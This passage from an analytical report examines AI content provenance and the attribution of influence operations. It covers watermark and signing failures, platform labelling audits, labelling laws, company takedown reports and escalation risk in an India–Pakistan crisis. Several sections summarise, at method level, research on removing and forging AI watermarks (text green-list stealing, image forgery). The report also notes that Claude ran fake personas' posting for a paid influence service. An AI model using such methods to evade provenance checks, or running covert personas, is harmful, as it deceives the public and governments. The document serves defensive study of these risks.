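Signing devices can also fail, as a Nikon camera did in 2025. On 27 August, Nikon released software that let its Z6III camera sign photographs. Within days, Adam Horshack, a member of a photography forum, made the camera sign an image it had not taken, according to heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*. He copied a raw file from another camera onto the Z6III's memory card and used the multiple-exposure function to combine it with a black frame. The camera signed the result, so he did not have to break any encryption.

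Nikon confirmed the fault on 4 September, suspended the service and then revoked every certificate it had issued. Revocation was the right response, but people who had used the camera properly in those first days lost their proof too. Revocation also works only if the checking program looks up whether a certificate is still valid, and PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) pointed out that those programs needed changes as well.

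The same sequence could happen during a border clash. If a photograph of a burning airfield carried a valid signature on Monday and the maker revoked the certificate on Thursday, governments would have had three days to act on the signature before it lost its value as proof.

### What platforms do with the marks

Most people see videos on social media, where they depend on the platform to read the mark and show a label. In 2025 The Washington Post uploaded a video made with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, to eight platforms. Only YouTube disclosed that it was AI-made, and it made the notice hard to find, according to *Platform Transparency Falters*.

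Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, ran a larger test in March 2026. Its reporter made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on five platforms that had promised to label AI-generated material.

| Platform | Share of AI content labelled |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | about half |
| TikTok | about a third |
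| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

Every platform tested except Instagram had improved since a similar audit the previous October. Labelling depended as much on the generator as on the platform. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's tools, according to the press standards body IPTC, while Meta did not appear to attach Content Credentials to files from its own AI site.

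These failures happened without any effort by an adversary. In other testing, Indicator found that saving an AI-made video on a laptop before uploading it elsewhere stripped the metadata that many platforms read, as did cropping it. In August 2026, Indicator looked for detectors from thirteen AI companies, found them for six, and fooled all but one.

### Removing a watermark

In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved that, under assumptions they consider natural, an attacker with realistic computing power can erase any watermark without badly damaging the output.

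The attacker needs a way to make small random changes to the text and a way to judge its quality. They change a few words, keep the new version if it is still good, and repeat. Eventually the text becomes one of the many good answers to the same request, only a tiny share of which happen to carry the watermark. This procedure removed the watermarks of three text schemes, including the green-list scheme, with only minor loss of quality. Its requirements also become easier to meet as AI improves, since better models are better judges of quality.

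Kirchenbauer and colleagues offered some reassurance by arguing that an attacker who could rewrite a text with an equally good unwatermarked model would not need the watermarked one. But open-weight models are already good enough for a propagandist who only wants fluent posts.

Tests on images give similar results. *MarkNull* (2026) applied nine removal methods to 20 pictures from Google's Imagen 3 and asked Gemini whether each still carried a SynthID mark. Eight removed the mark from all 20 pictures, and the ninth from none. A fast version of *MarkNull*'s own method takes half a second per image on one high-end graphics processor.

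Twenty images is a small sample, and Gemini gives only indirect access to the detector, but eight complete successes are hard to explain by chance. These results are consistent with the 99.98 percent that Gowal and colleagues measured, because that figure covers accidental damage from ordinary use, whereas *MarkNull* measured the effect of deliberate attacks. Gowal and colleagues write that perfect security is impossible and that they aimed to make the main attacks difficult and expensive.

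Removing a watermark may leave traces. *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (2026) trained a separate detector for each of six removal programs, and every detector could tell its program's output from clean images. Such traces would be useful because a person who removes a watermark usually wants to hide something. But each detector had learned from examples of its own program's output, and a covert operator could use a program that no detector has been trained on.

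### Forging a watermark

Text watermarks can be forged as well as removed. *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024) automated an attack that Kirchenbauer and colleagues had foreseen. The attacker sends a marked model ordinary requests and finds which words follow a given context more often than they do in unmarked text. These are roughly the words the watermark favours, known as its green list. The attacker then has another model favour those words, and its output passes as the first model's work. For less than $50, the attack could both forge and remove marks, with an average success rate above 80 percent. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond A Fixed Seal*, have since made the method more flexible by letting it choose its strategy as the text develops.

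The 2024 attack targeted green-list watermarks, so its success rate does not measure how easily anyone could forge Claude's mark.

Image forgers need even less material. In *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models*, Elsahar, Lacatusu and colleagues (2025) trained a program on computer-generated patterns, with no real watermarks, to judge whether a picture looks watermarked. They then altered pictures to raise or lower the program's score. The method needs one marked image and no knowledge of the watermarking system. *Optimization-Free Universal Watermark Forgery with Regenerative Diffusion Models* (2025) describes another method, which redraws a chosen picture, including a real photograph, so that it carries the watermark of a different image.

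One family of image watermarks is particularly vulnerable to forgery. Many image generators start from random noise and refine it into a picture, and these watermarks hide their signal in that starting noise. The detector runs the process backwards to recover the signal. *Reject and Report* (2026) points out that an attacker can do the same and copy the watermark without its owner ever finding out. In tests reported in *PGID* (2026), existing detectors for these watermarks accepted nearly 100 percent of forged images as marked. *PGID* proposes a detector that accepts fewer of them.

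SynthID adds its signal after the picture is finished, so it does not belong to that family. But a person can put it on a real photograph without forging it, because Google's tools mark pictures they edit as well as pictures they create. A person can upload a genuine photograph, ask for slightly warmer colours and receive almost the same photograph with an authentic AI watermark.

### When real evidence carries an AI mark

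Suppose the recording of the Indian general is genuine, and an officer leaked it to stop the attack. Somebody who wants the attack to succeed posts a copy that carries an AI mark, and this copy spreads faster than the original. Pakistani analysts test the copy with a public checker, learn that an AI tool was involved, and dismiss a real warning. *Reject and Report* describes this danger as amplifying the "liar's dividend", the benefit that liars gain once everybody knows that convincing fakes exist.

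The odds method shows how much a possible forger costs. Suppose that before testing a clip, analysts think it equally likely that a marking AI tool made it or that a camera recorded it. If forgery is impossible, the figures from Gowal and colleagues give:

likelihood ratio = 0.9998 / 0.001 ≈ 1,000, or 99.9 percent

Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that somebody has tried to put a mark on the clip if it is genuine, and that such attempts succeed nine times in ten:

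likelihood ratio = 0.9998 / (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 11, or about 92 percent

The analysts would still judge a fake more likely, but they would discard real evidence about one time in twelve. Improving the detector would barely help, since almost all of the remaining doubt comes from the forger. With a 50 percent chance of an attempted forgery, the ratio falls to about 2.

Two checks can restore some of the lost certainty. Analysts can look for an earlier copy of the clip, since a forger who adds a mark to a circulating video can't add it to the version already posted. The AI company can also check the image against its own records. Gowal and colleagues suggest storing a compact description of each image a generator produces and accepting a mark only if the picture also matches a stored description. A mark copied onto an unrelated photograph would fail that test. The photograph with warmer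 colours would pass, but the company's logs, if it kept them, might show that the user had uploaded the original.

### The tool and the person who used it

A genuine watermark identifies only the tool, and even the company that owns the key may learn nothing about the user from it. The company could encode more in the mark. The SynthID variant that Gowal and colleagues tested can carry 136 bits in one picture, easily enough to number every account a company has. They describe using such data to tell apart companies that share the system. If a provider did encode accounts, the number would lead investigators only to whatever name and payment card the user had supplied, and only if the provider cooperated.

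A mark can nonetheless help investigators identify which company to ask. It can also mislead them, as a planted language slip can, because a forger could use a Chinese video generator to make an Indian audience blame Beijing or its ally Pakistan.

A missing watermark is even weaker evidence. The software that runs a model usually adds the watermark, and anyone who runs an open-weight model controls that software. Google has published the code for its text watermark, and Google's documentation says a widely used programming library includes it, but an operator has to switch it on. In 2024 Christ, Gunn and colleagues proposed building a watermark into the model's parameters, where the user could not simply turn it off, and proved that it resists removal under certain assumptions. This works only if the developer adds the watermark before release, because nobody can add one to the copies of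 unmarked models that people have already downloaded.

If 30 percent of AI-made clips in circulation still carry a readable mark, finding none would lower the probability that a clip is AI-made from 50 to about 41 percent. If covert operators avoid marking tools and only 2 percent of their clips carry a mark, the probability would fall to just 49.5 percent. OpenAI's guidance for developers warns that a "not detected" result does not rule out that its own models or anyone else's made the content.

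### Labelling rules in the EU, China, India and Pakistan

The EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that machines can read and detect. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December, according to the Japanese consultancy TIMEWELL (2026). About 190 organisations have signed a code of practice that explains how to comply.

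The rules exempt very short text, as the Australian magazine Information Age reports. The exemption makes statistical sense because few 25-word comments would pass the test, but it excludes the format that many influence operations use most. The European Commission's *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026) treats watermarks as one of five methods, along with marks in the structure of a text, metadata, company logs and software that looks for signs of AI writing.

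China's labelling rules for AI-generated content have applied since 1 September 2025. AI services must add a label that people can see or hear, and another in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden label and warn users about material that appears to be synthetic. The rules forbid removing or forging labels. However, a user can ask for a version without the visible label if the user accepts responsibility for labelling it and the company keeps a record of the request for at least six months. Chinese investigators can consult these records, but a foreign government normally cannot.

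India amended its internet rules in February 2026. Services that create synthetic audio, images or video must label it prominently and, where technically feasible, embed permanent metadata that identifies the service. Large platforms must ask users whether an upload is synthetic and take technical steps to check the answer. The amendment also cut the deadline for removing unlawful material from 36 hours after an official order to three. The shorter deadline may stop a dangerous fake, but it gives officials very little time to find out whether a video that embarrasses the government is fake.

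Pakistan appears to have no labelling requirement. A 2025 amendment to its cybercrime law sets a prison term of up to three years for knowingly spreading false information likely to cause fear or unrest, but it does not require AI companies to mark what their systems produce.

Whether AI-generated text carries a watermark depends more on company policy than on national borders. Anthropic marks Claude's text worldwide because it does not yet have a reliable way to limit the mark to Europe, so a user in Lahore receives marked text although Pakistani law does not require it. OpenAI has introduced its text watermark only in the EU, so the same user's ChatGPT text carries no mark.

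## What company takedown reports show

Companies decide how much the public learns about misuse of their AI systems. A company that removes an influence operation from its service may publish a takedown report, which describes the operation and usually names a country or organisation behind it. OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic publish these reports, which supply much of the public evidence on whether investigators can still identify operators who use generative AI.

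### The record from 2024 to late 2026

Meta can count an operation's followers, while the AI companies must search the internet to learn how far the operation's material spread. The companies also choose their cases differently. Meta aims to report every network it removes for coordinated inauthentic behaviour, according to its *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers the most notable and novel cases the company found, which it does not consider typical.

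OpenAI grades an operation's reach on the six-point Breakout Scale. An operation scores 1 if it stays within one community or platform, and 2 if it spreads to several communities on one platform or to one community across several platforms. It scores 6 if it triggers a policy response or violence. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* reports that none of the five operations OpenAI described in May 2024 scored above 2. According to The Decoder, they included Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese campaign, and Bad Grammar, a Russian network that posted political comments on Telegram.

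Operators have since found more varied uses for AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes a Chinese actor that placed long anti-American articles in mainstream Latin American news outlets. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) covers a returning operation, probably Russian, that used ChatGPT to write prompts for other companies' video generators. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) links a content farm to Rybar, a network of Russian origin.

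OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a Chinese campaign called "Data Center Bandwagon". The operators used comments and images to claim that AI data centres were raising electricity prices for average families. OpenAI thought they probably belonged to a private company that worked for provincial governments. OpenAI needs those data centres, so it has an interest in this finding. The campaign barely spread, and it is not evidence that American objections to data centres come from China.

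Google reported in *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) that influence operators used its Gemini model for research, translation and creating personas, and that Iranians accounted for about three quarters of this use. Anthropic found a service that ran more than 100 fake personas for paying clients. According to Candid.Technology, Claude wrote the personas' posts and decided when they should comment on, like or share other users' posts. Renée DiResta, who studies online propaganda, notes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) that Anthropic's 2026 report describes Iranian state propagandists using Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns.

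The table lists the main cases. A dash means that the row has no audience figure.

| Operation | Named origin | Strength of the attribution | Use of AI | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad Grammar, Spamouflage and three others (OpenAI, May 2024) | Russia, China, Iran and others | Mostly a country; the Iranian group by name | Comments, articles, debugging code | 2 or lower out of 6 |
| Use of Gemini (Google, January 2025) | Mostly Iran | Country, and some known groups | Research, personas, translation | – |
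| Articles in Latin America (OpenAI, February 2025) | China | Country; some bylines named a Chinese company | Long articles | Mainstream news outlets |
| Influence for hire (Anthropic, 2025) | None | No link to a state found | Posts, and decisions on when to react | Thousands of real accounts contacted |
| Video prompts (OpenAI, October 2025) | Russia | "Likely" | Prompts for other video generators | – |
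| Rybar content farm (OpenAI, February 2026) | Russia | Linked to a named network | Translation and other text | – |
| Balochistan Diaries (Meta, March 2026) | Pakistan | Named military department | Target selection, text, video presenters | About 64,000 Page and 5,000 Instagram followers |
| Ruposters (Meta, March 2026) | Russia | Named company, high confidence | None described | About 238,000 Page and 36,000 Instagram followers |
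| Data Center Bandwagon (OpenAI, June 2026) | China | "Likely"; probably a private company | Comments and images | Little spread |
| ANO Dialog in Armenia (Meta, August 2026) | Russia | Named state-linked organisation | Personas with matching videos | About 9,600 Page and 10,400 Instagram followers |
| Network for hire (Meta, August 2026) | Israel | Individuals; clients unnamed | Automated comments | About 32,500 Page and 248,000 Instagram followers |
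| Iranian state propaganda (Anthropic, September 2026) | Iran | State propagandists | Campaign doctrine | – |
| Dark Clark (OpenAI, October 2026) | Russia | Country; possible link to a named group | Internal reports, forged documents, audio scripts | 5 out of 6 |
| Bogus Bylines (OpenAI, October 2026) | Iran | Country; probably a commercial firm | Articles, pitches to editors, comments | 4 out of 6 |

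Follower counts are a poor measure of influence. An Iranian network that Meta removed in late 2025 had about 41,000 followers on Instagram, yet almost no real people engaged with it. In 2025 OpenAI examined an X account called Focus Lens News, which had 17,000 followers. The account was created in 2014 under another name, posted for three days and then went unused for almost ten years. OpenAI suspected that the operators had taken it over from someone else and gained its followers that way.

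### The front in Latin America and the seven journalists

The two highest scores in the table come from OpenAI's report of 8 October 2026. The company named the Russian operation Dark Clark after Mia Clark, the invented head of the Social Research Center, the operation's front in Latin America. OpenAI had evidence that the users ran the centre rather than just working for it, because they had ChatGPT draft reports discussing pay scales and whom to hire or fire (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*).

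OpenAI could say less about who employed the users. The users asked about Politology, a successor to the Wagner Group's influence business, far more than about any other Russian organisation. Politology's staff would have reason to ask such questions, but so would a rival contractor. OpenAI mentioned the connection but did not attribute the operation to any agency or company.

Some of the forgeries provoked official reactions. In May 2026, during anti-government protests in Bolivia, the group released a fake recording of a state water company employee saying that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off the water to La Paz. The government denied it. In another fake recording, Ukraine's consul in Ecuador appeared to insult Ecuadorians.

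The operators also said they had impersonated an education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian news outlet reported that one such event took place. After a Polish report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring people who professed support for Bandera, according to NPR.

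The Bolivian recording is the closest case in the table to the invented clip of the Indian general. It did not need a large network of followers, and a government had to answer it during a crisis. OpenAI published its attribution about five months later.

AI was a minor part of this success. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to report to their superiors, and OpenAI found that they sometimes took credit for events they had not caused. The reports also helped expose them. Darren Linvill, whose team at Clemson University found the first PRISONBREAK accounts, told NPR that the Russians' attempt to save themselves work "helped get them caught".

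The Iranian operation, Bogus Bylines, depended more on AI. Its operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to write pitches to editors and polish long articles, mostly about the US-Iran war. They published nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. One outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers, according to Antoniuk. NBC News found at least 21 of the articles, under four of the invented names, on the British site Middle East Monitor.

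OpenAI thought the operation resembled the work of a commercial firm acting for a client, but could not identify the firm. The articles and comments drew few reactions, so the score of 4 measures how far the material spread, not whether it changed anyone's mind.

### The Pakistani military's network

In late 2025 Meta removed a network that it attributed to Inter-Services Public Relations (ISPR), the Pakistani military's public relations wing. The network targeted the Pakistani public, promoting national unity and the central government in the name of people from Balochistan, a province where armed separatists fight the state.

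The network made a military campaign look like a local movement. It was small, with 23 Facebook accounts, 8 Pages and 14 Instagram accounts, and it spent about $3,000 on advertising, mostly in Pakistani rupees. Its fake accounts had Baloch names and stolen photographs of people in regional dress. They praised Baloch culture and shared pictures of Baloch flags, and some posed as journalists or activists, including an invented journalist called Abbas Bugti. The accounts ran the Pages, bought the advertisements and promoted a blog called The Balochistan Diaries, which had its own website and was also on X and YouTube.

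Meta considered the range of AI use notable:

- The operators used AI tools to pick out potential targets.
- Language models wrote posts and comments in English, Urdu and other languages.
- Video generators created lifelike "journalists", who appeared in interviews on the network's Pages.
- AI tools helped to build and promote the website and probably to write its articles.

Users in the network also appeared to post AI-generated comments that praised Pakistan's government and criticised its regional rivals. Meta does not name the rivals, though India is the obvious one. Pakistan accuses India of supporting the Baloch separatists, which India denies, so even a domestic campaign on this subject involves the dispute between the two countries.

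The journalists were fake personas, but the network was not a false flag. Its message suited its real operator, so investigators who asked who benefited would have looked in the right direction.

Meta attributed the operation to ISPR, a department of Pakistan's military, despite the use of AI. This is more precise than most attributions in the table, but Meta published little evidence for it. The company says its investigation began with information from another company, and payments in rupees fit almost any Pakistani operator. Outsiders also had limited evidence in April 2019, when Facebook removed a network and blamed ISPR employees. The Atlantic Council's DFRLab had received the list of accounts in advance, but its *Pakistan Army’s Covert Social Network* reports too little public evidence to fully prove the link.

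Meta's public summary, *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), calls this "a domestic Pakistani network" and leaves out the military. The summary also describes the Russian and Chinese networks only by country, so the omission probably doesn't reflect political caution. The full report plainly names ISPR, part of the military, even though Meta exchanges information with Pakistani authorities about terrorist groups and had a working relationship to protect.

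### The forecasts of 2023

In January 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, Josh Goldstein, Girish Sastry, Renée DiResta and colleagues published *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, a forecast of how propagandists would use language models. They expected lower costs to attract more propagandists and to make firms that sell influence more important. They also expected operators to produce more text and try new tactics, such as chatbots that talk to people individually. Messages would become more persuasive, and harder to discover because operators would no longer need to copy and paste.

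The forecast of widespread adoption was right. Every network in Meta's August 2026 report used some generative AI, which Meta describes as a marked change from a year earlier. Firms for hire also appear in Anthropic's 2025 case, the Israeli network and probably Bogus Bylines. But such firms existed before language models, and the main source countries have not changed. Social Media Today quotes Meta's 2024 count of 39 networks from Russia, 31 from Iran and 11 from China since 2017. By August 2026 the totals were 53, 41 and 14.

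Influence operations have also begun to use AI for more than writing text faster. Claude decided when to like a post, and the Pakistani network used AI to choose its targets.

The forecast about quality has had mixed results. *Cheap Tricks* (2025), by the network-mapping company Graphika, covers nine influence operations, including some that Graphika linked to Russia and China. Operators had come to rely on AI to create content and fake influencers, but most of the output was poor and attracted little engagement. The Iranian articles are a counterexample, since editors accepted some of them. Linvill thinks a similar operation would have struggled to get articles accepted a few years earlier.

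These findings are compatible because a propagandist who floods a platform with images can tolerate bad ones, while a writer who has to get past an editor benefits from polished prose. DiResta's 2026 article treats the influence of such campaigns on public opinion as an open question.

Takedown reports cannot show whether AI has made propaganda harder to discover, because they cover only the operations that were discovered. Meta expects the defenders' advantage to be temporary and thinks the next contest may depend more on scale and speed of adaptation than on content quality.

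### Operations missing from the record

An operation enters the public record only if a company catches it and then chooses to publish. For two countries, A and B, this gives:

reported A / reported B = (operations A / operations B) × (catch rate A / catch rate B) × (publication rate A / publication rate B)

Suppose two rivals, A and B, each run 20 networks. A platform catches ten of A's and five of B's, perhaps because its investigators know A's methods better. It publishes all ten cases from A but only one from B, where it has staff and customers to protect.

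reported A / reported B = (20 / 20) × (0.5 / 0.25) × (1 / 0.2) = 10

The public record then contains ten networks from A and one from B, although both countries ran equally many. Analysts who take their prior odds from this record would start their next case at 10:1 that A is responsible, or 91 percent. The correct odds for a newly caught network would be 2:1, or 67 percent, because A's networks are twice as likely to be caught. The platform's publishing habits should not affect the estimate, but outsiders cannot correct for them.

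Facebook's handling of an Indian network shows that the share of takedowns that companies publish can vary. In September 2023 The Washington Post reported that the company's investigators had found hundreds of fake accounts that praised the Indian Army's conduct in Kashmir and accused Kashmiri journalists of sedition. They traced the accounts to the Chinar Corps, the army formation stationed in the Kashmir Valley. Executives in Facebook's New Delhi office objected to removing the accounts because they did not want to antagonise the government and feared that local staff could be imprisoned for treason. The accounts stayed up for about a year, until senior executives ordered their removal, and Facebook did not make its usual public announcement.

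Twitter removed a similar network in 2022 and gave the data to the Stanford Internet Observatory, which published *My Heart Belongs to Kashmir*. Twitter did not say who ran it. The Stanford researchers found that the content suited the Chinar Corps' aims but could not attribute the network from public evidence.

In its public reports, Meta blames Pakistan's military for covert networks in 2019 and 2026, while it was journalists who made the Indian Army's network public. A reader who relied on Meta alone would conclude that only one of the two armies runs such networks. Pakistani officials could fairly point to this difference in any future dispute over an attribution, even if the finding against ISPR is correct.

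Companies sometimes publish findings against powerful governments, as Meta did in November 2022 when it linked a network to people associated with the US military. The Indian case shows that a country's absence from the reports proves little, but it does not show that companies always give in to pressure.

Outsiders can check some parts of a takedown report more easily than others. Journalists confirmed the planted articles in Bogus Bylines because the articles were public. Meta gives approved researchers an archive of posts from removed networks and publishes technical indicators, but the posts alone seldom show who ran a network. Companies also check one another. Meta shared information with OpenAI about a Russian network aimed at Africa, and OpenAI investigated separately and removed the network's accounts from its own service. This is stronger evidence than one company's claim, though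 OpenAI was following up on Meta's suspicion rather than reaching it independently.

### What would show that AI had defeated attribution

Fewer takedown reports would be weak evidence, since a company might have cut its investigators or decided to publish less. A single unsolved case would not be enough either, because investigators left many cases open before generative AI existed.

Comparing similar networks with and without AI would provide better evidence. If investigators could name an organisation behind far fewer of the networks that used AI, AI would be a plausible cause. Meta's March 2026 report allows a very small comparison, since it describes six networks and mentions AI in three. Meta named an organisation behind one of those three (ISPR) and one of the other three (Ruposters), but six cases are too few to show a trend. The August report gives account numbers for twelve networks,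 and Meta named an organisation behind three, but all twelve used AI. Almost every operator now uses AI, so there are few networks without it left for comparison.

Leaked files could provide another test, because they list operations whether or not a platform caught them. Suppose a propaganda firm's files list 20 operations from before it adopted AI, of which platforms had removed 12 and correctly named the firm behind 9. A second leak covers 20 operations from after the switch, and it might look worse in two ways.

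| | Operations removed | Firm correctly named | Share of removed operations attributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 12 of 20 | 9 | 75% |
| After AI, if attribution fails | 12 of 20 | 2 | 17% |
| After AI, if detection fails | 3 of 20 | 2 | 67% |

The second row would be strong evidence that attribution had become harder. The third would show that the platforms were missing more operations but could still identify the firm behind most of those they caught. In either case, researchers would need to check that the firm had not also changed its hosting, payments or contractors, since those changes could produce the same numbers.

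A controlled exercise would avoid this difficulty. Two teams could run campaigns on a closed test network with the same kinds of accounts, machines and payments, one writing its material by hand and the other using an open-weight model. Investigators who did not know which team ran which campaign would then try to name the operators and state their confidence. If, over enough trials, they failed more often against the AI team, the model would be the likely reason. The exercise should also count confident wrong answers separately from unsolved cases, since a government is more likely to retaliate against a named culprit than an unknown one.

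## How a wrong attribution could lead to escalation

A confident wrong answer about who made a fake does harm only if somebody acts on it. Suppose a forged video shows gunmen killing pilgrims at a shrine in India. No such attack took place, but many Indians blame Pakistan's government for it. Five things have to happen before the forgery ends in an Indian airstrike:

1. **Reach:** the video gets to decision-makers, or to a public angry enough to put pressure on them.
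2. **Belief:** they take it to be real.
3. **Blame:** they conclude that the rival government was responsible.
4. **Response:** leaders judge that it calls for armed force.
5. **Delay:** nobody corrects the mistake before the aircraft strike.

The probability of the whole chain is the product of the five probabilities, each assuming the earlier steps have happened. The numbers in this table are invented.

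| Step | Calm period | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Belief | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Blame | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Response | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Delay | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| **All five** | **0.00045, about 1 in 2,200** | **0.024, about 1 in 42** |

No step is more than four times as likely in the crisis as in the calm period, yet the whole chain is 53 times as likely. Nobody has measured these probabilities, and either total could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. The gap between the columns is easier to defend, because a crisis plausibly makes every step more likely. Leaders watch the news more closely, expect the worst of the rival and have less time to check. The chain ends in one armed response on false grounds. A nuclear exchange would need several more steps, which the table leaves out.

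### Fakes that name their own culprit

The clip of the Indian general announcing an invasion at dawn works differently from the shrine video. Believing the clip also settles the blame, because the threat comes from an Indian officer in uniform, so that step has a probability of 1:

crisis: 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.03, or about 1 in 33

calm: 0.2 × 0.3 × 1 × 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.0009, or about 1 in 1,100

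The shortcut doubles the risk in calm times but raises it by only a quarter in a crisis, because people were going to blame the rival anyway. The clip is also harder to disprove. A police officer can visit the shrine and find the pilgrims alive, but nobody outside the Indian army can easily establish what a general told his officers in a closed room.

A government may instead recognise a forgery but wrongly blame the rival for making it. The only mistake here is about who made it, and this case probably carries the least risk, because few leaders would bomb a neighbour over a video they know is false. If the chance of an armed response falls from 0.2 to 0.01 and the other values stay as in the crisis column, the total drops to 0.0012, or about 1 in 830.

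The most dangerous combination may be a real massacre and a forged link to the rival government, such as a fake recording of an intelligence officer instructing the killers. The public already knows that people died and wants revenge before the recording appears, so the forger only has to convince them that the rival government was responsible. A militant group that carried out the attack would have a motive to forge the link and would know in advance when to release it.

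### Many fakes in one crisis

Generative AI makes it cheap to produce fakes by the hundred, so it is tempting to multiply the risk of one fake by their number. With 50 fakes at 0.024 each, that gives 1.2, which is impossible for a probability. The correct calculation for independent fakes is the chance that at least one succeeds:

1 − (1 − 0.024)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.70

That figure is also misleading because the fakes are not independent. They all reach the same leaders, in the same mood, with the same advisers checking them. Suppose that in nine crises out of ten the leaders are too cautious for any fake to move them, while in the tenth each fake has a 24 percent chance of provoking a strike. The average risk per fake is still 0.024, but the chance that at least one of the 50 provokes a strike is only about 10 percent, because in nine crises out of ten all 50 fail.

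One fake can also change the chance that another succeeds. People who have seen ten fakes exposed may doubt the eleventh, and they may equally doubt a genuine warning. But checkers who are busy with ten fakes will take longer to reach the eleventh, which makes a late correction more likely. Whether doubt or delay has the stronger effect probably depends on how many competent checkers a government has and how many fakes reach them in the same few hours.

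### How sure a government has to be

A government that suspects its rival must decide how much certainty justifies a strike. Let p be the probability that the rival government is guilty, B the benefit of punishing the right government and C the cost of punishing the wrong one. Striking is worthwhile, on this simple reckoning, if pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which means:

p > C / (B + C)

If hitting the wrong government is three times as bad as hitting the right one is good, the threshold is 75 percent. In the earlier invented example, the 98 percent probability that people in the rival country were responsible exceeds that threshold, but the 49 percent probability that their government was responsible does not.

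A crisis lowers the threshold for punishment. If leaders fear that an unanswered attack will invite another, they may value punishing the guilty party three times as highly. The threshold then falls to 3/6, or 50 percent, and the 49 percent estimate is almost enough to act on. The formula also leaves out the option of investigating for another week, which is often the best choice and the one political pressure rules out first. If a government is known for blaming its rival quickly, third parties can also attack it and expect the rival to be punished.

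### Experiments on retaliation

In *Responding to Uncertainty*, Hedgecock and Sukin (2023) asked members of the public how they would respond to hypothetical attacks, varying whether the attack was digital or physical, how much damage it did, when the victim learned who was responsible and how certain the attribution was. Support for retaliation was high whatever the scale of the damage. Uncertain or long-delayed attribution reduced it for both physical and digital attacks.

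Doubt about who is responsible seems to limit public anger. A wrong attribution is therefore most dangerous when a government announces it quickly and confidently, and a false flag is meant to create that confidence.

Public support for retaliation also depends on the type of attack. According to Hedgecock and Sukin, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found in 2019 that the public was less willing to support retaliation for a cyberattack than for a physical attack with the same effects. Hedgecock and Sukin also cite evidence that people prefer restraint after foreign interference in elections. Schneider's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (2026) suggests that cyber operations do not stir the same emotions as more overt uses of power. Election interference is the closest of these cases to an influence operation, so the evidence suggests that ordinary propaganda is less likely to create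 public pressure to retaliate. This evidence is less applicable to a fake video of a massacre, because viewers who believe it are reacting to what looks like a physical attack.

Other surveys and simulations also found restraint. In one with 800 respondents, reported in The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018), about 52 percent chose to de-escalate, 30 percent preferred minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18 percent wanted escalatory offensive action. Jensen and Valeriano (2019), in *What do we know about cyber escalation*, concluded from simulations and surveys that cyber operations give leaders a way out of escalation. A leader under pressure to act can order a hack instead of a military strike.

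*Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (Sukin and Hedgecock, 2026) reports a study of 735 cadets at the US Military Academy. Every cadet read about an attack in Somalia with casualties among American soldiers and Somali civilians. The attack was either armed or digital, and the attacker was Iran's army, an insurgent group sponsored by Iran, or an insurgent group with no stated sponsor. Cadets were more inclined to escalate when a state could deny responsibility for the attack, but the responses they chose were milder.

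Sukin and Hedgecock compare escalation to a ladder. A deniable attack is on a low rung, where one step up has only minor consequences and may deter the next attack, whereas an open attack by a national army is already on a high rung, where another step would have severe consequences. If the same logic applies to influence operations, the most likely reaction to a fake blamed on a rival is a small step up, such as expelling diplomats or running a counter-campaign. Even small steps are escalation, and several in a short time could add up.

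Sukin and Hedgecock also report that 58 percent of the cadets guessed that a state sponsor was involved, and link this to the detail that the attackers had crossed a border. Cadets are more hawkish than civilians, and they are training to be junior officers, who do not decide on war. But the blame step depends on the same error, a tendency to see a state behind an attack even without evidence that it gave the orders.

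*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) came closest to studying nuclear decisions. Its wargame had 580 players in 115 teams, each team acting as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a dispute with a nuclear-armed neighbour. Some teams had a cyber weapon that would probably stop the neighbour from launching its nuclear missiles. Some learned that the neighbour had such a weapon against them, some were in both positions and some in neither. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up an uprising in a disputed region. In the second, it invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first.

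| Team's position | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Had the cyber weapon only | 41% | 21% |
| Had it and was vulnerable to one | 38% | 11% |
| Was vulnerable only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

Players who feared that their own weapons might not work mostly held back, while those who believed they had an advantage took more risks. If the four groups were about equal in size, 21 percent is only about six teams, so the exact figures are uncertain. No opponent responded to the teams' moves, and everyone knew who had invaded. The game involved misplaced confidence in a weapon, so applying it to misplaced confidence in an attribution is an extrapolation, though Hedgecock and Sukin's survey points in the same direction.

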